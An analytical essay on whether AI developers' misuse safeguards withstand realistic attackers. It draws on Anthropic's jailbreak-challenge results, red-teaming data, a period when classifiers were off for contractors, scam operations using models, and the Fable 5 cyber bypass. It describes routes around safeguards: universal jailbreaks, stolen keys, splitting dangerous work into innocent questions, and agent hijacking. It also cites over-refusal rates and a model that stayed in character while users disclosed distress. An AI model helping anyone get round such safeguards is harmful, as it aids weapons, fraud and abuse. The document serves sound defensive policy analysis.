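| Route | Who could take it | Why Anthropic thought the risk was low |
|---|---|---|
| Use a universal jailbreak that is easy to find online | Anyone patient enough to search and keep going | Such jailbreaks should be rare, and Anthropic would notice and fix them |
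| Find a universal jailbreak alone | A skilled jailbreaker | Bounty hunters and other red-teamers would probably find it first |
| Get a secret one from somebody else | A person with money or contacts | The seller would have to keep it from Anthropic, and buying it risks detection |
| Exploit an exemption for trusted users | An impostor who passes the vetting, or a thief with a customer's access key | Anthropic vets these users and monitors what they do |
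| Steal the model's weights | Skilled hackers | Security controls would defeat the vast majority of attackers |
| Use a copy made from weights that somebody else stole | Anyone who can find the copy | The thief would have to spread it without Anthropic finding out and shutting it down |
| Ask innocent-looking questions that add up to something dangerous | Someone who knows the subject well enough to split the work up | Anthropic trained the classifiers to catch this too |

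Attackers need to be good at jailbreaking only if they find a jailbreak on their own. Others can rely on patience, money, a false identity, hacking or knowledge of the subject. Red-teaming is good evidence about jailbreaks that people find, post or sell, because somebody has to discover each one first. It is much weaker evidence about attackers who steal model weights or use a false identity.

Anthropic argues that an attacker relying on secret jailbreaks would have to outpace everyone else who hunts for them. This is convincing for a hobbyist but less so for a team that hires several hunters and keeps their findings secret, because fixing a different jailbreak reported by a bounty hunter does not necessarily block the team's. Anthropic's partial answer is that defences trained against one category of jailbreak can also work against entirely new ones.

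Innocent-looking questions now seem a bigger problem than in 2025, because the toxin researcher described earlier got a lot of help through what looked like ordinary science. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because individual requests may look harmless even when they are part of work towards a weapon. Some customers would have to give up arrangements under which Anthropic keeps no data.

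### One day in five to ten

Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. It gave no calculation for this judgement. The share of days depends on how often people publish such jailbreaks and how long Anthropic takes to fix them. The estimate would allow for a new public jailbreak every 25 to 50 days if each fix took five days, or every five to ten days if each took one day.

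Anthropic had some evidence that it could make such repairs quickly. It split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming into an older and a newer half, and trained a classifier on variations of the older ones. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The new classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5% of one set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%.

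If attackers could get past the safeguards on only one day in five to ten, this would help trained scientists more than novices, because it takes expertise to know in advance what to ask. Someone with that expertise can save up questions. With 60 questions and time to ask 20 on each open day, they would need three open days, which would take about 15 to 30 days to come along. A novice's questions arise one at a time, as experiments fail, so a novice would be stuck for days at a stretch and would have to find a new jailbreak after each repair.

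Anthropic claimed less assurance against attackers who need only brief help, and left them out of its main analysis. It acknowledged that a novice might quickly get a useful plan and carry it out alone, and that it was unsure how likely this was. Its classifiers are still meant to block short exchanges.

The exclusion has become harder to defend as models have improved. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August assessment, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that an attacker may be held up by only one or a few bottlenecks, and that a single exchange could remove one. This applies to trained people with a specific gap in their knowledge, who seem to gain most from current models. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model could save even experts substantial time by giving them specific information. Anthropic's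 assurance is therefore weakest for skilled attackers who need only a little help, and they may be the ones the company most needs to stop.

### Four people out of 339

The evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find comes mainly from a public challenge. Contestants tried to get a model protected by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and a grader scored each answer against a list of details. Anthropic reports that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and four of them got through all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and at least 33 each.

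The 50-hour average includes only the people who succeeded. The other 335 did not finish, so a typical contestant would probably need more than 50 hours, if they could do it at all. But for an attacker who only has to copy somebody else's jailbreak, the relevant time is the fastest person's.

The remaining questions were still hard after contestants found a strategy that worked. Contestants who had seven answers needed at least three hours of active effort to get the eighth, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more strictly, requiring a trivially easy way to rewrite any question. The four contestants might not have found one by that definition.

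The successful answers were also less detailed than those of a model without safeguards. Their average scores, summed over the eight questions, were about 69% of that model's. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many jailbreaks damage a model's abilities, but it acknowledges that contestants moved on as soon as they passed a question. On one question, their answers scored slightly higher than those of the model without safeguards, so someone who kept trying might have closed much of the gap on the others.

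In an earlier study, 405 invited red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. To count, a jailbreak had to yield about as much detail as an unguarded model on most questions. The public challenge had a lower standard, with a pass mark below the unguarded model's average on every question. This difference could explain why four people found a universal jailbreak in the public challenge, even though the classifiers were similar.

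Neither group attacked the classifiers that Anthropic went on to use. Those were smaller and meant to block fewer harmless requests, so Anthropic warns that they may have been less robust. Anthropic also found that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others, so results from the challenge, which covered only chemistry, may not apply to other subjects. In automated tests that replayed successful attacks from earlier bounty hunting, the version Anthropic planned to release blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for an earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. The new version also blocked 99.7% of known jailbreaks applied to 25 harmful biology questions. These results suggest that it was at least as good against old attacks, but they don't measure how well it would block new attacks that people devise.

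### What 50 skilled hours would stop

Few novices working alone would get through. All 339 contestants had already beaten the classifiers once, and almost 99% of them still failed to finish. Their answers were also graded, so they knew when one was good enough, while a novice who knows no chemistry has nobody to ask. Fifty hours of work is not much of a deterrent, since it is little more than a full-time week in a project that may last months. The main barrier for novices is that few people have the skill to jailbreak the classifiers, and that barrier fails if one of those people shares a jailbreak with them.

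A funded team can hire someone with the skill to find a jailbreak. Anthropic calculates that its top bounty pays $520 an hour for a jailbreak that takes 50 hours to find, or $26,000 in total. A criminal would probably have to pay more, but the bounty gives a rough idea of the price. That amount would use up most of the $30,000 budget that Clymer and colleagues give their novice, but only a small part of a $1 million budget. If every further question took three hours, as the eighth did at best, 60 questions would take another 180 hours, which a team with months to work could also manage. Against such a team, the developer depends on noticing the activity and banning the accounts.

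A group of experts may need only one or two answers, so the more relevant result for them is that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question. Experts can also judge an answer without a grader, which lets them skip some of the rounds of feedback. The first question may have been easy, and a single answer about chemistry is far from enough to make a weapon. But the challenge measured how hard it is to get sustained help, so it provides little evidence that the classifiers would stop an expert who is missing one fact.

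### Later classifiers and faster experts

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. That reduction should stop most people who try a few tricks and give up, but the figure, like xAI's refusal target, is less informative about persistent attackers.

The UK AI Security Institute's testers needed five hours to break the safeguards against biological misuse, a tenth of the average in Anthropic's public challenge. The difference probably reflects how much better a professional team is than even skilled contestants. It doesn't show that safeguards have weakened, because the models, questions and rules all differed. The biological safeguards took about 30 times as long to break as those against other harmful content. Such figures become outdated quickly, though, as the 40-fold difference between two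 models released six months apart showed.

Mowshowitz infers from Anthropic's August assessment that the institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than all of Anthropic's other sources, and he doubts that even the institute is close to the limit of what is possible. If he is right, Anthropic's argument about secret jailbreaks looks weaker. Anthropic assumed that its many bounty hunters would probably find a jailbreak before any single attacker did, but one small team has outdone them. The institute may have had access and cooperation that criminals would lack. A criminal group would also struggle to recruit people that good, though a state would find it easier.

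There is less evidence about OpenAI's biological and chemical safeguards. FAR.AI tried and failed to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is some evidence that the safeguards can withstand attackers who copy known methods. A figure in expert hours would show how long they would withstand a professional who develops new methods, but FAR.AI's result does not.

Known misuse has also done little to test the newest safeguards. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that, apart from one campaign to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse Anthropic described in September involved its Fable or Mythos models. It also mentions a user who asked Google's Gemini for a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents, a request so blunt that an ordinary refusal should be enough to stop it.

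More depends on the classifiers in the newer models. According to ai.rud.is, the public Claude Fable 5 and the invitation-only Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has classifiers that block more. Anyone who reliably got past them would have Mythos 5's abilities.

### Risk ratings in 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". This assessment covered individuals or small groups with limited resources and relied on the ASL-3 protections to stop them. For novel weapons, the report covered moderately resourced teams, some with expert backing, and rated the risk as low but with substantial uncertainty.

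In February, the only measure Anthropic listed against novel weapons was continued monitoring of its models' capabilities, with classifier guards as a possibility for later. Novel weapons therefore had weaker safeguards than known ones, even though the harm would be worse and the attackers stronger. Anthropic reasoned that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet help teams developing such weapons. This is defensible if safeguards should depend on how much a model helps attackers, and the guards against known weapons would presumably have blocked some of the same requests. But Anthropic had to notice in time when a model became useful to those teams.

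Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers events up to 15 July. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic again rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. Mowshowitz reports the overall biological risk rating as low but not negligible.

Anthropic also quantified the threat from novel weapons, which developers seldom do. According to Mowshowitz, it gives each potential attacker a 1% to 10% chance of trying to make such a weapon, and each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success. If an attempt succeeds, there is a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Anthropic's estimates of the total risk per decade range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50. Multiplying the three chances gives a risk of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for a single attacker, so the totals are consistent with about ten potential attackers.

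Mowshowitz thinks a 1% to 10% chance of an attempt is too low if the attackers include large states that believe they could succeed. He also objects to treating 1 in 50 as the top of the estimated range when the whole model is so uncertain. That range spans a factor of 400, which completely changes how much it would be worth spending to stop one more class of attacker. Even so, a 2% chance per decade of something much worse than COVID-19 would justify very strong safeguards, and Anthropic considers that figure high but not absurd.

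The August assessment also updates some of the seven routes, including one in which someone hijacks an exempt customer's AI agent by planting instructions in material the agent reads. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic judged this route extremely unlikely to contribute seriously to a weapon. It argued in part that anyone who could hijack agents reliably would already be doing so on a large scale to get free use of the models, and no such operation seems to exist. This evidence is indirect, but it is better than a developer's word that its models resist hijacking.

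Stricter checks on customers make it harder to get unguarded answers through an account, which may give well-resourced attackers more reason to steal the model's weights. An attacker can also copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a route the 2025 list did not include. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's defences against such copying clearly reduced what the copy learned about coding and hacking, but had mixed results for biology.

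### Eleven months without classifiers

In the most serious known failure of Anthropic's biological safeguards, which involved no jailbreak, the classifiers did not run on any of its contractors' conversations with its models. Anthropic pays these contractors, through outside firms, to talk to the models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's August report, reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations.

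The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so there was no record of suspicious requests to review. The outside firms had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic admitted that many of those firms could not have screened out "even CB-1 threat actors", the people with basic technical training whom the classifiers were meant to stop. It added that an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job, which would have been enough to avoid the blocking. For eleven months, an attacker with such a job would not have needed 50 hours of skilled jailbreaking.

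Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its 2025 report that it would treat any period without working output classifiers as somewhat worse than one with a universal jailbreak in circulation, and that it expected such periods to be rare. One had already begun or was about to begin. The classifiers were off every day for 50,000 contractors, but the general public was not affected, which limits the comparison with one day in five to ten.

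Once it discovered the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had typed during the period for harmful biological content. The Next Web gives the results:

| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams, who used the same system | 757 | Not reported |
| From deliberate red-teaming | 378 | A random sample of 30 |
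| Others | 62 | All of them |
| Total | 1,197 | |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmful or legitimate purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That conclusion is probably right, since few people want to make such weapons and staff found no sign of anyone trying. But they checked least thoroughly where an attacker was most likely to be. Anthropic named red-teaming as the job an attacker could have used, and dangerous questions from a red-teamer look like part of the work. If the random sample came from the flagged transcripts, staff left about 348 of them unread. As many as one in ten of those could be a problem even though staff found nothing in the sample of 30.

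The argument from short conversations is also weaker than it sounds. The average contractor had more than 2,600 exchanges over the eleven months, so someone could have asked dozens of questions in separate short conversations over several weeks, which is how Anthropic expects a novice to use a model. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to look at everything each person asked, not just the length of each conversation.

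Contractors also caused a second lapse. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few of them had exploited a flaw to get an access key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic fixed the flaw the day it learned of it. Mowshowitz thinks it's unlikely anyone used the access for weapons, and suspects that people who claim to have beaten the classifiers have often bypassed them instead.

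An internal setting left the classifiers off for eleven months, and no outside red-teamer trying to jailbreak the public product would have come across it. Anthropic's February report had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. In August, The Next Web reports, the company raised its risk rating for that earlier period from very low to low. It said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an outside review of the August report.

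## Whether stopping casual users is enough for lesser harms

Most misuse of AI models is much less dangerous than biological weapons, and the graded requirement lets a developer spend less on preventing it. The argument is that stopping casual users is enough for lesser harms. That standard is reasonable for many requests, but it works badly for organised fraud, sexual images of real people, and users who are a danger to themselves or others.

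### The case for stopping only casual users

Someone who wants to do minor harm can often manage without a model. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, tested 14 models for the UK AI Security Institute, including two that had lost their safety training. Even those two gave detailed, hard-to-find guidance in only 10.7% of their answers. A scammer may therefore lose little information when a model refuses to help, although one of the two was a small model far less capable than current ones.

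A single incident also does limited damage, and the developer can then ban the user and block the trick. With the invented scams discussed earlier, a fix within a week prevented almost all the loss.

The other part of the case is that strict safeguards also burden everyone else. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) measured how often six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI refused harmless requests in August 2026. *RefusalBench* (2026) did the same for biology, giving each model 12 harmless research prompts five times each.

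| Harmless requests | Models | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| An older general test set (Jordan) | Six models | 0.4% to 2.8% |
| A harder general test set (Jordan) | Six models | 15.2% to 45.2% |
| Biology research (*RefusalBench*) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.7% |
| Biology research (*RefusalBench*) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% |

Test sets like these use prompts that look dangerous but aren't, so refusal rates in everyday use are much lower. The biology figures are also rough because they rest on few prompts, but they give an idea of how often a very strict safeguard refuses harmless requests. The published rates imply that both Claude models refused all the other prompts in the test, which the researchers did not class as harmless. Models from Amazon, DeepSeek and Mistral refused at most one attempt in 180, harmless or not.

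A developer may accept wrongly refusing some honest requests to keep people away from pathogens. For scams, even a low error rate blocks many honest people for each scammer stopped, because so few of the people who ask for help with a message are scammers. Suppose a million people ask and 1,000 are scammers. A filter that wrongly refuses 2.8% of honest requests turns away almost 28,000 honest people to stop at most 1,000 scammers.

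Where harmful requests are easy to recognise, a developer can refuse them without refusing many honest users. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 responded safely to most single harmful requests and had one of the lowest rates of wrongful refusal among recent models. Safe handling of harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless ones don't always improve together. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but gave somewhat more bad answers to harmful ones than its predecessor.

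### Organised fraud

Fraud seems suited to a light safeguard because each loss is small compared with a catastrophe. Mai and colleagues cite average losses of just over £10,000 when criminals impersonate a chief executive, and £106 million a year across Britain from romance fraud. They worked with police and policy officials to write requests for help with those two crimes and identity theft. Each test gave a model two requests at each of six stages, from planning the crime to reaching more victims.

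Of 20,088 answers, 88.5% were refusals or too generic to use, and 5.6% contained material that a criminal could use immediately. For the two models without safety training, 22.5% of answers contained such material, so ordinary refusal training seems to reduce it considerably.

This is encouraging about casual users but is weaker evidence about organised ones. The three types of criminal, from a lone amateur to an organised group, got almost the same answers, and differences between models were about 14 times as large as differences between types. But the types differed in domain expertise, while all of them used only low-effort jailbreaks and sent a fixed list of requests, whatever the model replied. A real group can rephrase a request, switch to another model or hire somebody with jailbreak skill. Mai and colleagues expect that more sophisticated jailbreaks would get more help.

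Organised scammers also want help with writing rather than information. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of trafficking. These operations befriend people online for weeks and then press them to put money into fake investments. The researchers asked 34 of the interviewees about AI, and all 34 reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish messages, translate them and draft replies, which models also routinely do for honest users.

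Even if a scam syndicate could find the same information with a search engine, a model could help it by doing the work of its staff. In one operation that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of about 300 people spent their time finding victims and winning their trust through scripted conversations. Insiders said that forced labour was still cheaper than automating this work. If so, models offer syndicates limited help for now, but will help them more as they get cheaper to use.

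Models may also be better than people at running scams. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers exchange messages for a week with a person and a model, and told them both were human. Each partner then asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% of them and the person 18%, or about ten volunteers compared with four. The two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners had only six hours of training, so a model's advantage over an experienced scammer could be smaller.

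Three widely used content filters flagged none of the scam conversations that researchers ran through them. A stricter filter of the same kind would also have difficulty catching them, because a message that builds trust with a victim looks like any other friendly message.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a case with a similar pattern. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, and used Claude to play most of the people on them. In two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real users, who paid to keep talking. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages, or more than 90 per user. The studio also hired people for video calls to reassure users who became suspicious.

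The studio did not need a skilled jailbreaker. Anthropic found that the studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and that no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled.

Repair was also harder here than in the invented example, because there was no single jailbreak to block. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the studio had bought its access through resellers that replace accounts in bulk. After Anthropic banned the reseller platform in one of the biology cases, its operator returned within days. Members of a hacking group in the same report, one of whom ran an online shop for stolen payment cards, spent about three weeks using an access key stolen from a victim. Banning the group's own accounts would not have affected that key.

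A safeguard against organised fraud therefore has to withstand an attacker with money and many accounts, but perhaps no more jailbreak skill than a casual user. Making the model refuse more would catch few such operations. Developers would do more by limiting how many accounts one customer can open, checking who is paying, and looking for thousands of similar conversations with a common source.

### Sexual images of real people and children

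With sexual images of real people, the first success does most of the harm. Nobody can take back an image once other people have copied it, so banning the user or patching the safeguard comes too late for the person in it. The offender may be a classmate or former partner who has no technical skill but will keep trying because they want to target that particular person. The term "casual user" implies that unskilled people also give up easily, which is a poor assumption here.

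The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The act makes no exception for casual offenders, and it is no defense that the image was easy to make or that another program would have made the same one. But the act covers publishing and removing images, and it doesn't specify how strong an attacker an image generator must withstand.

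Strict safeguards also burden fewer legitimate users here than they do for scams. Nobody has a legitimate need for a sexual image of a child, and few people need one of a real adult who has not agreed to it. Safeguards may wrongly refuse some doctors, artists and people editing holiday photographs, but they are a much smaller group than people who write messages. In the expected-harm calculation, a small burden on legitimate users can justify stopping more persistent attackers, even if each success harms one person.

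Developers do have absolute rules for part of this area. Anthropic, for example, instructs Claude never to create romantic or sexual content involving minors. That instruction doesn't establish how much effort it would take to make Claude break it. Outsiders can't easily find out, because in many countries a red-teamer who obtained a sexual image of a minor could be committing a crime.

Offenders can also download an image model and run it without safeguards, so no company can prevent all of this harm alone. That limits how much a strict safeguard can reduce the harm overall, but it's a poor excuse for a company whose own product made the image.

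### Users who are a danger to themselves or others

When someone asks a model about suicide, the user is the one at risk and usually isn't attacking the model's safeguards. They may not know how to jailbreak the model or want to get past a refusal. The safeguards can still fail them without an attack.

Anthropic tests for this with single messages in three groups. Some show clear risk, such as a message from a user in crisis asking about methods. Others are harmless, such as questions about research on suicide prevention. The rest are ambiguous, because the user could be writing fiction or hinting at real distress. Refusing more of the ambiguous messages would not obviously be better, because it would turn away novelists and researchers, and someone in distress who gets a curt refusal may stop talking. The safeguard has to produce a good answer, which is harder to specify than a refusal.

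A safeguard also has to work when the conversation is about something else. In a few of the dating-app exchanges, users told the invented character about serious illness or acute distress. The model's reasoning mentioned the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had broken its rules by getting around its safeguards. These are claims in a lawsuit, not findings. But if OpenAI's account is right, a teenager got past safeguards meant to protect him, which counts against those safeguards.

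A person can still carry out planned violence after an AI company has flagged and banned their account. OpenAI confirmed that it banned the shooter's account about eight months before the February 2026 attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. It had considered telling the police but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold. The case shows the limits of a safeguard that only removes access, because people can carry out a shooting without a model's help. The ban does not establish that ChatGPT contributed to the attack.

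A stronger safeguard against such violence might therefore mean more reports to the police rather than more resistance to jailbreaks. Reports, like refusals, can be mistaken, because many people write violent stories or say things in anger. A visit from the police is much worse for them than a blocked request.

### What developers require

For most of these harms, developers rely on older and simpler measures than they use against weapons. Anthropic's ASL-2 deployment standard, the level below ASL-3, called for a usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests, and systems to detect misuse. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3, it added classifier guards aimed at weapons. The promise to withstand "persistent attempts" at misuse also covered only weapons. A persistent scammer or stalker therefore faces mostly the older measures.

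OpenAI draws a similar line in its *Preparedness Framework*, tracking only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. A suicide cannot be undone, but one death is far below what the framework counts as severe. Romance scams existed long before chatbots, so they might also fail to qualify as "net new".

OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion under the framework. It relies instead on the Model Spec (its rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Romance scams use persuasion to get money. Investigations are probably the most useful of the three measures against organised scammers, because investigators can look at a whole operation. But OpenAI did not specify how large or well funded an operation the investigations should be able to stop.

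No major developer appears to publish an attacker assumption for this tier. Anthropic publishes how often its models respond safely to harmful test prompts and how often they refuse harmless ones. Those rates are useful for comparing models, but they describe responses to prompts, so they don't show whether a model would withstand a casual user or a syndicate with 300 staff. The three criminals in the UK AI Security Institute's fraud tests are the closest thing to a published list of attackers, but they are part of a test rather than a developer's commitment.

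For most of the dozens of harms in a usage policy, developers could fairly object that writing down an attacker for each would produce a lot of paperwork and little safety. The objection is weaker for fraud, because Anthropic already investigates organised groups and knows a good deal about how they get access. The UK AI Security Institute points out that criminals conceal fraud and that incident reports often omit which model they used or how its defences performed. Developers are among the few who could supply that information.

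### When a lesser harm needs a stronger safeguard

A high volume of lesser harms should raise the requirement if one operator can cause them all. Refusal training deals fairly well with a thousand unconnected people who each ask for one scam message. But an operator with thousands of invented characters is a single attacker, and the developer should judge the harm of the whole campaign. Individual victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, far less than the $1 billion threshold in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, but Gressel and colleagues report that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years.

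Safeguards must be stronger against organised attackers, even when the volume of misuse is lower, because these attackers can replace banned accounts and learn from each refusal. In some scam compounds, managers already hand out collections of prompts that have worked.

An identifiable victim matters most when the harm is permanent and few people have a legitimate reason to request the content. Both are true of sexual images of real people, so a developer should assume an offender who has little skill but will keep trying for weeks. If the user is the person at risk, there may be no attacker to plan for beyond the casual user. The safeguard then has to work almost every time for someone who isn't trying to defeat it, and the number of hours a jailbreaker needs would be a poor measure of that.

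None of this supports requiring every safeguard to withstand the same attacker. A scam safeguard that could withstand the world's best jailbreakers would probably have missed the dating apps, and it would have refused many honest people. It would help to grade harms by more than the size of the worst single incident. For a crude insult, a plagiarised essay or instructions that anyone can find in a library, stopping casual users is enough, and a developer could say so in its policy. For organised fraud, the same policy could require safeguards to withstand an attacker with, say, $100,000 and 1,000 accounts.

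## Cyber misuse and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

A developer can design its safeguards to withstand different attackers for fraud and for pathogens because it knows roughly how bad each harm is, but the harm from hacking is harder to judge. A request to find flaws in software might come from the engineer who maintains it or from a gang that wants to break into it, and the same list of flaws would help both. The same software often runs both a hobbyist's website, where a break-in may cause only embarrassment, and a hospital, where people may die.

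The harm also depends on what other tools can do. A model helps an attacker far more by pointing out a flaw that nobody knew about than by pointing out one that every free scanner finds, which gains the attacker almost nothing. The severity of a request therefore depends on who is asking, what they will attack and how good the alternatives are, and a classifier guard that reads only the request has little of this information. In June 2026, a disagreement about how to judge such requests led the US government to act against Anthropic, which took its two strongest models offline for almost three weeks.

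### Anthropic's four categories

After the models returned, Anthropic published the rules it wants the classifiers to apply in Claude Fable 5, its public model. They sort requests about hacking into four categories. (An exploit is code that uses a flaw to break into a system, and a penetration tester is someone who breaks in with the owner's permission to test the defences.)

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
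|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, copying out stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would struggle to find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
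| Benign use | Fixing simple or known flaws, debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, though the classifiers will block some by mistake |

The categories rank requests mainly by how much more useful they are to attackers than to defenders, not by the damage an attack would do. Anthropic admits that defenders regularly do some of the activities on its prohibited list, such as testing whether they can evade antivirus software. It blocks these activities anyway because they have a high potential for harm and are often used in real attacks. These classifiers do not cover scams.

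High-risk dual use is the hardest category to police. A penetration tester and a criminal do the same things, and only the system owner's permission distinguishes them. Anyone can claim to have permission, so for now Anthropic wants the classifiers to block both.

Finding flaws falls into one of the two dual-use categories, depending on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. This is a sensible test of uplift, but it is awkward for a classifier to apply, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until somebody has found it, and the flaws other models can find change whenever a competitor releases a better model.

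Anthropic handles this uncertainty with what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block even requests that are probably harmless, so only those that look very clearly safe get through. A wider margin blocks more honest users but misses fewer dangerous requests. It also helps protect against jailbreaks, because someone who gets only slightly past the classifiers reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than in any earlier launch.

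When the classifiers block a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Honest users still get an answer, so a strict safeguard burdens them less than it would if the request were simply refused. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that at least 95% of early sessions ran without such a handover. The share was probably lower for people who work in security. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they joked on launch day about basic defensive tasks that Fable 5 would not do.

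### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. They got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Before the launch, testers from the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic itself had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

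Within three days, the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. The researchers had tested the models on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that they got past the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

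On 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on both models. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so the company suspended both models for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised the models would have to go offline, Lutnick told him this was the goal.

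Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they worked with several agencies on new safeguards. On 26 June, the government let a first group of about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

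In the letter that lifted the controls, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, the Commerce Department reserves the right to reimpose them if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

### What the bypass gave an attacker

Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass provided no uplift. It tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the researchers had reached into the safety margin and obtained routine defensive work.

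Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty programme, came to the same conclusion after Anthropic privately gave her the report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the results showed a model doing its most valuable work for defenders, and that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at defence. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that she found the technique easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

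More than a hundred security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were good but not unique at finding and exploiting flaws, and that other commercial and open models could reproduce the reported results. Their view is informative about the tools they use every day, but it carries less weight on the bypass, because Moussouris appears to have been the only outside expert who had read the report, and Anthropic had chosen her.

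Administration officials gave a very different account. They said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, likewise called the workaround a jailbreak of the guardrails separating the public model from those abilities.

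Anthropic's comparison does not fully answer this claim. Amazon's test code contained flaws that weak models could find, so the results can't show how Fable 5 would have done on a flaw that only Mythos 5 can find. Someone would have had to try the same technique on flaws of that kind to settle the matter. Anthropic states that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5, and officials state that it exposed all of them, but neither side has published a test that would let outsiders decide.

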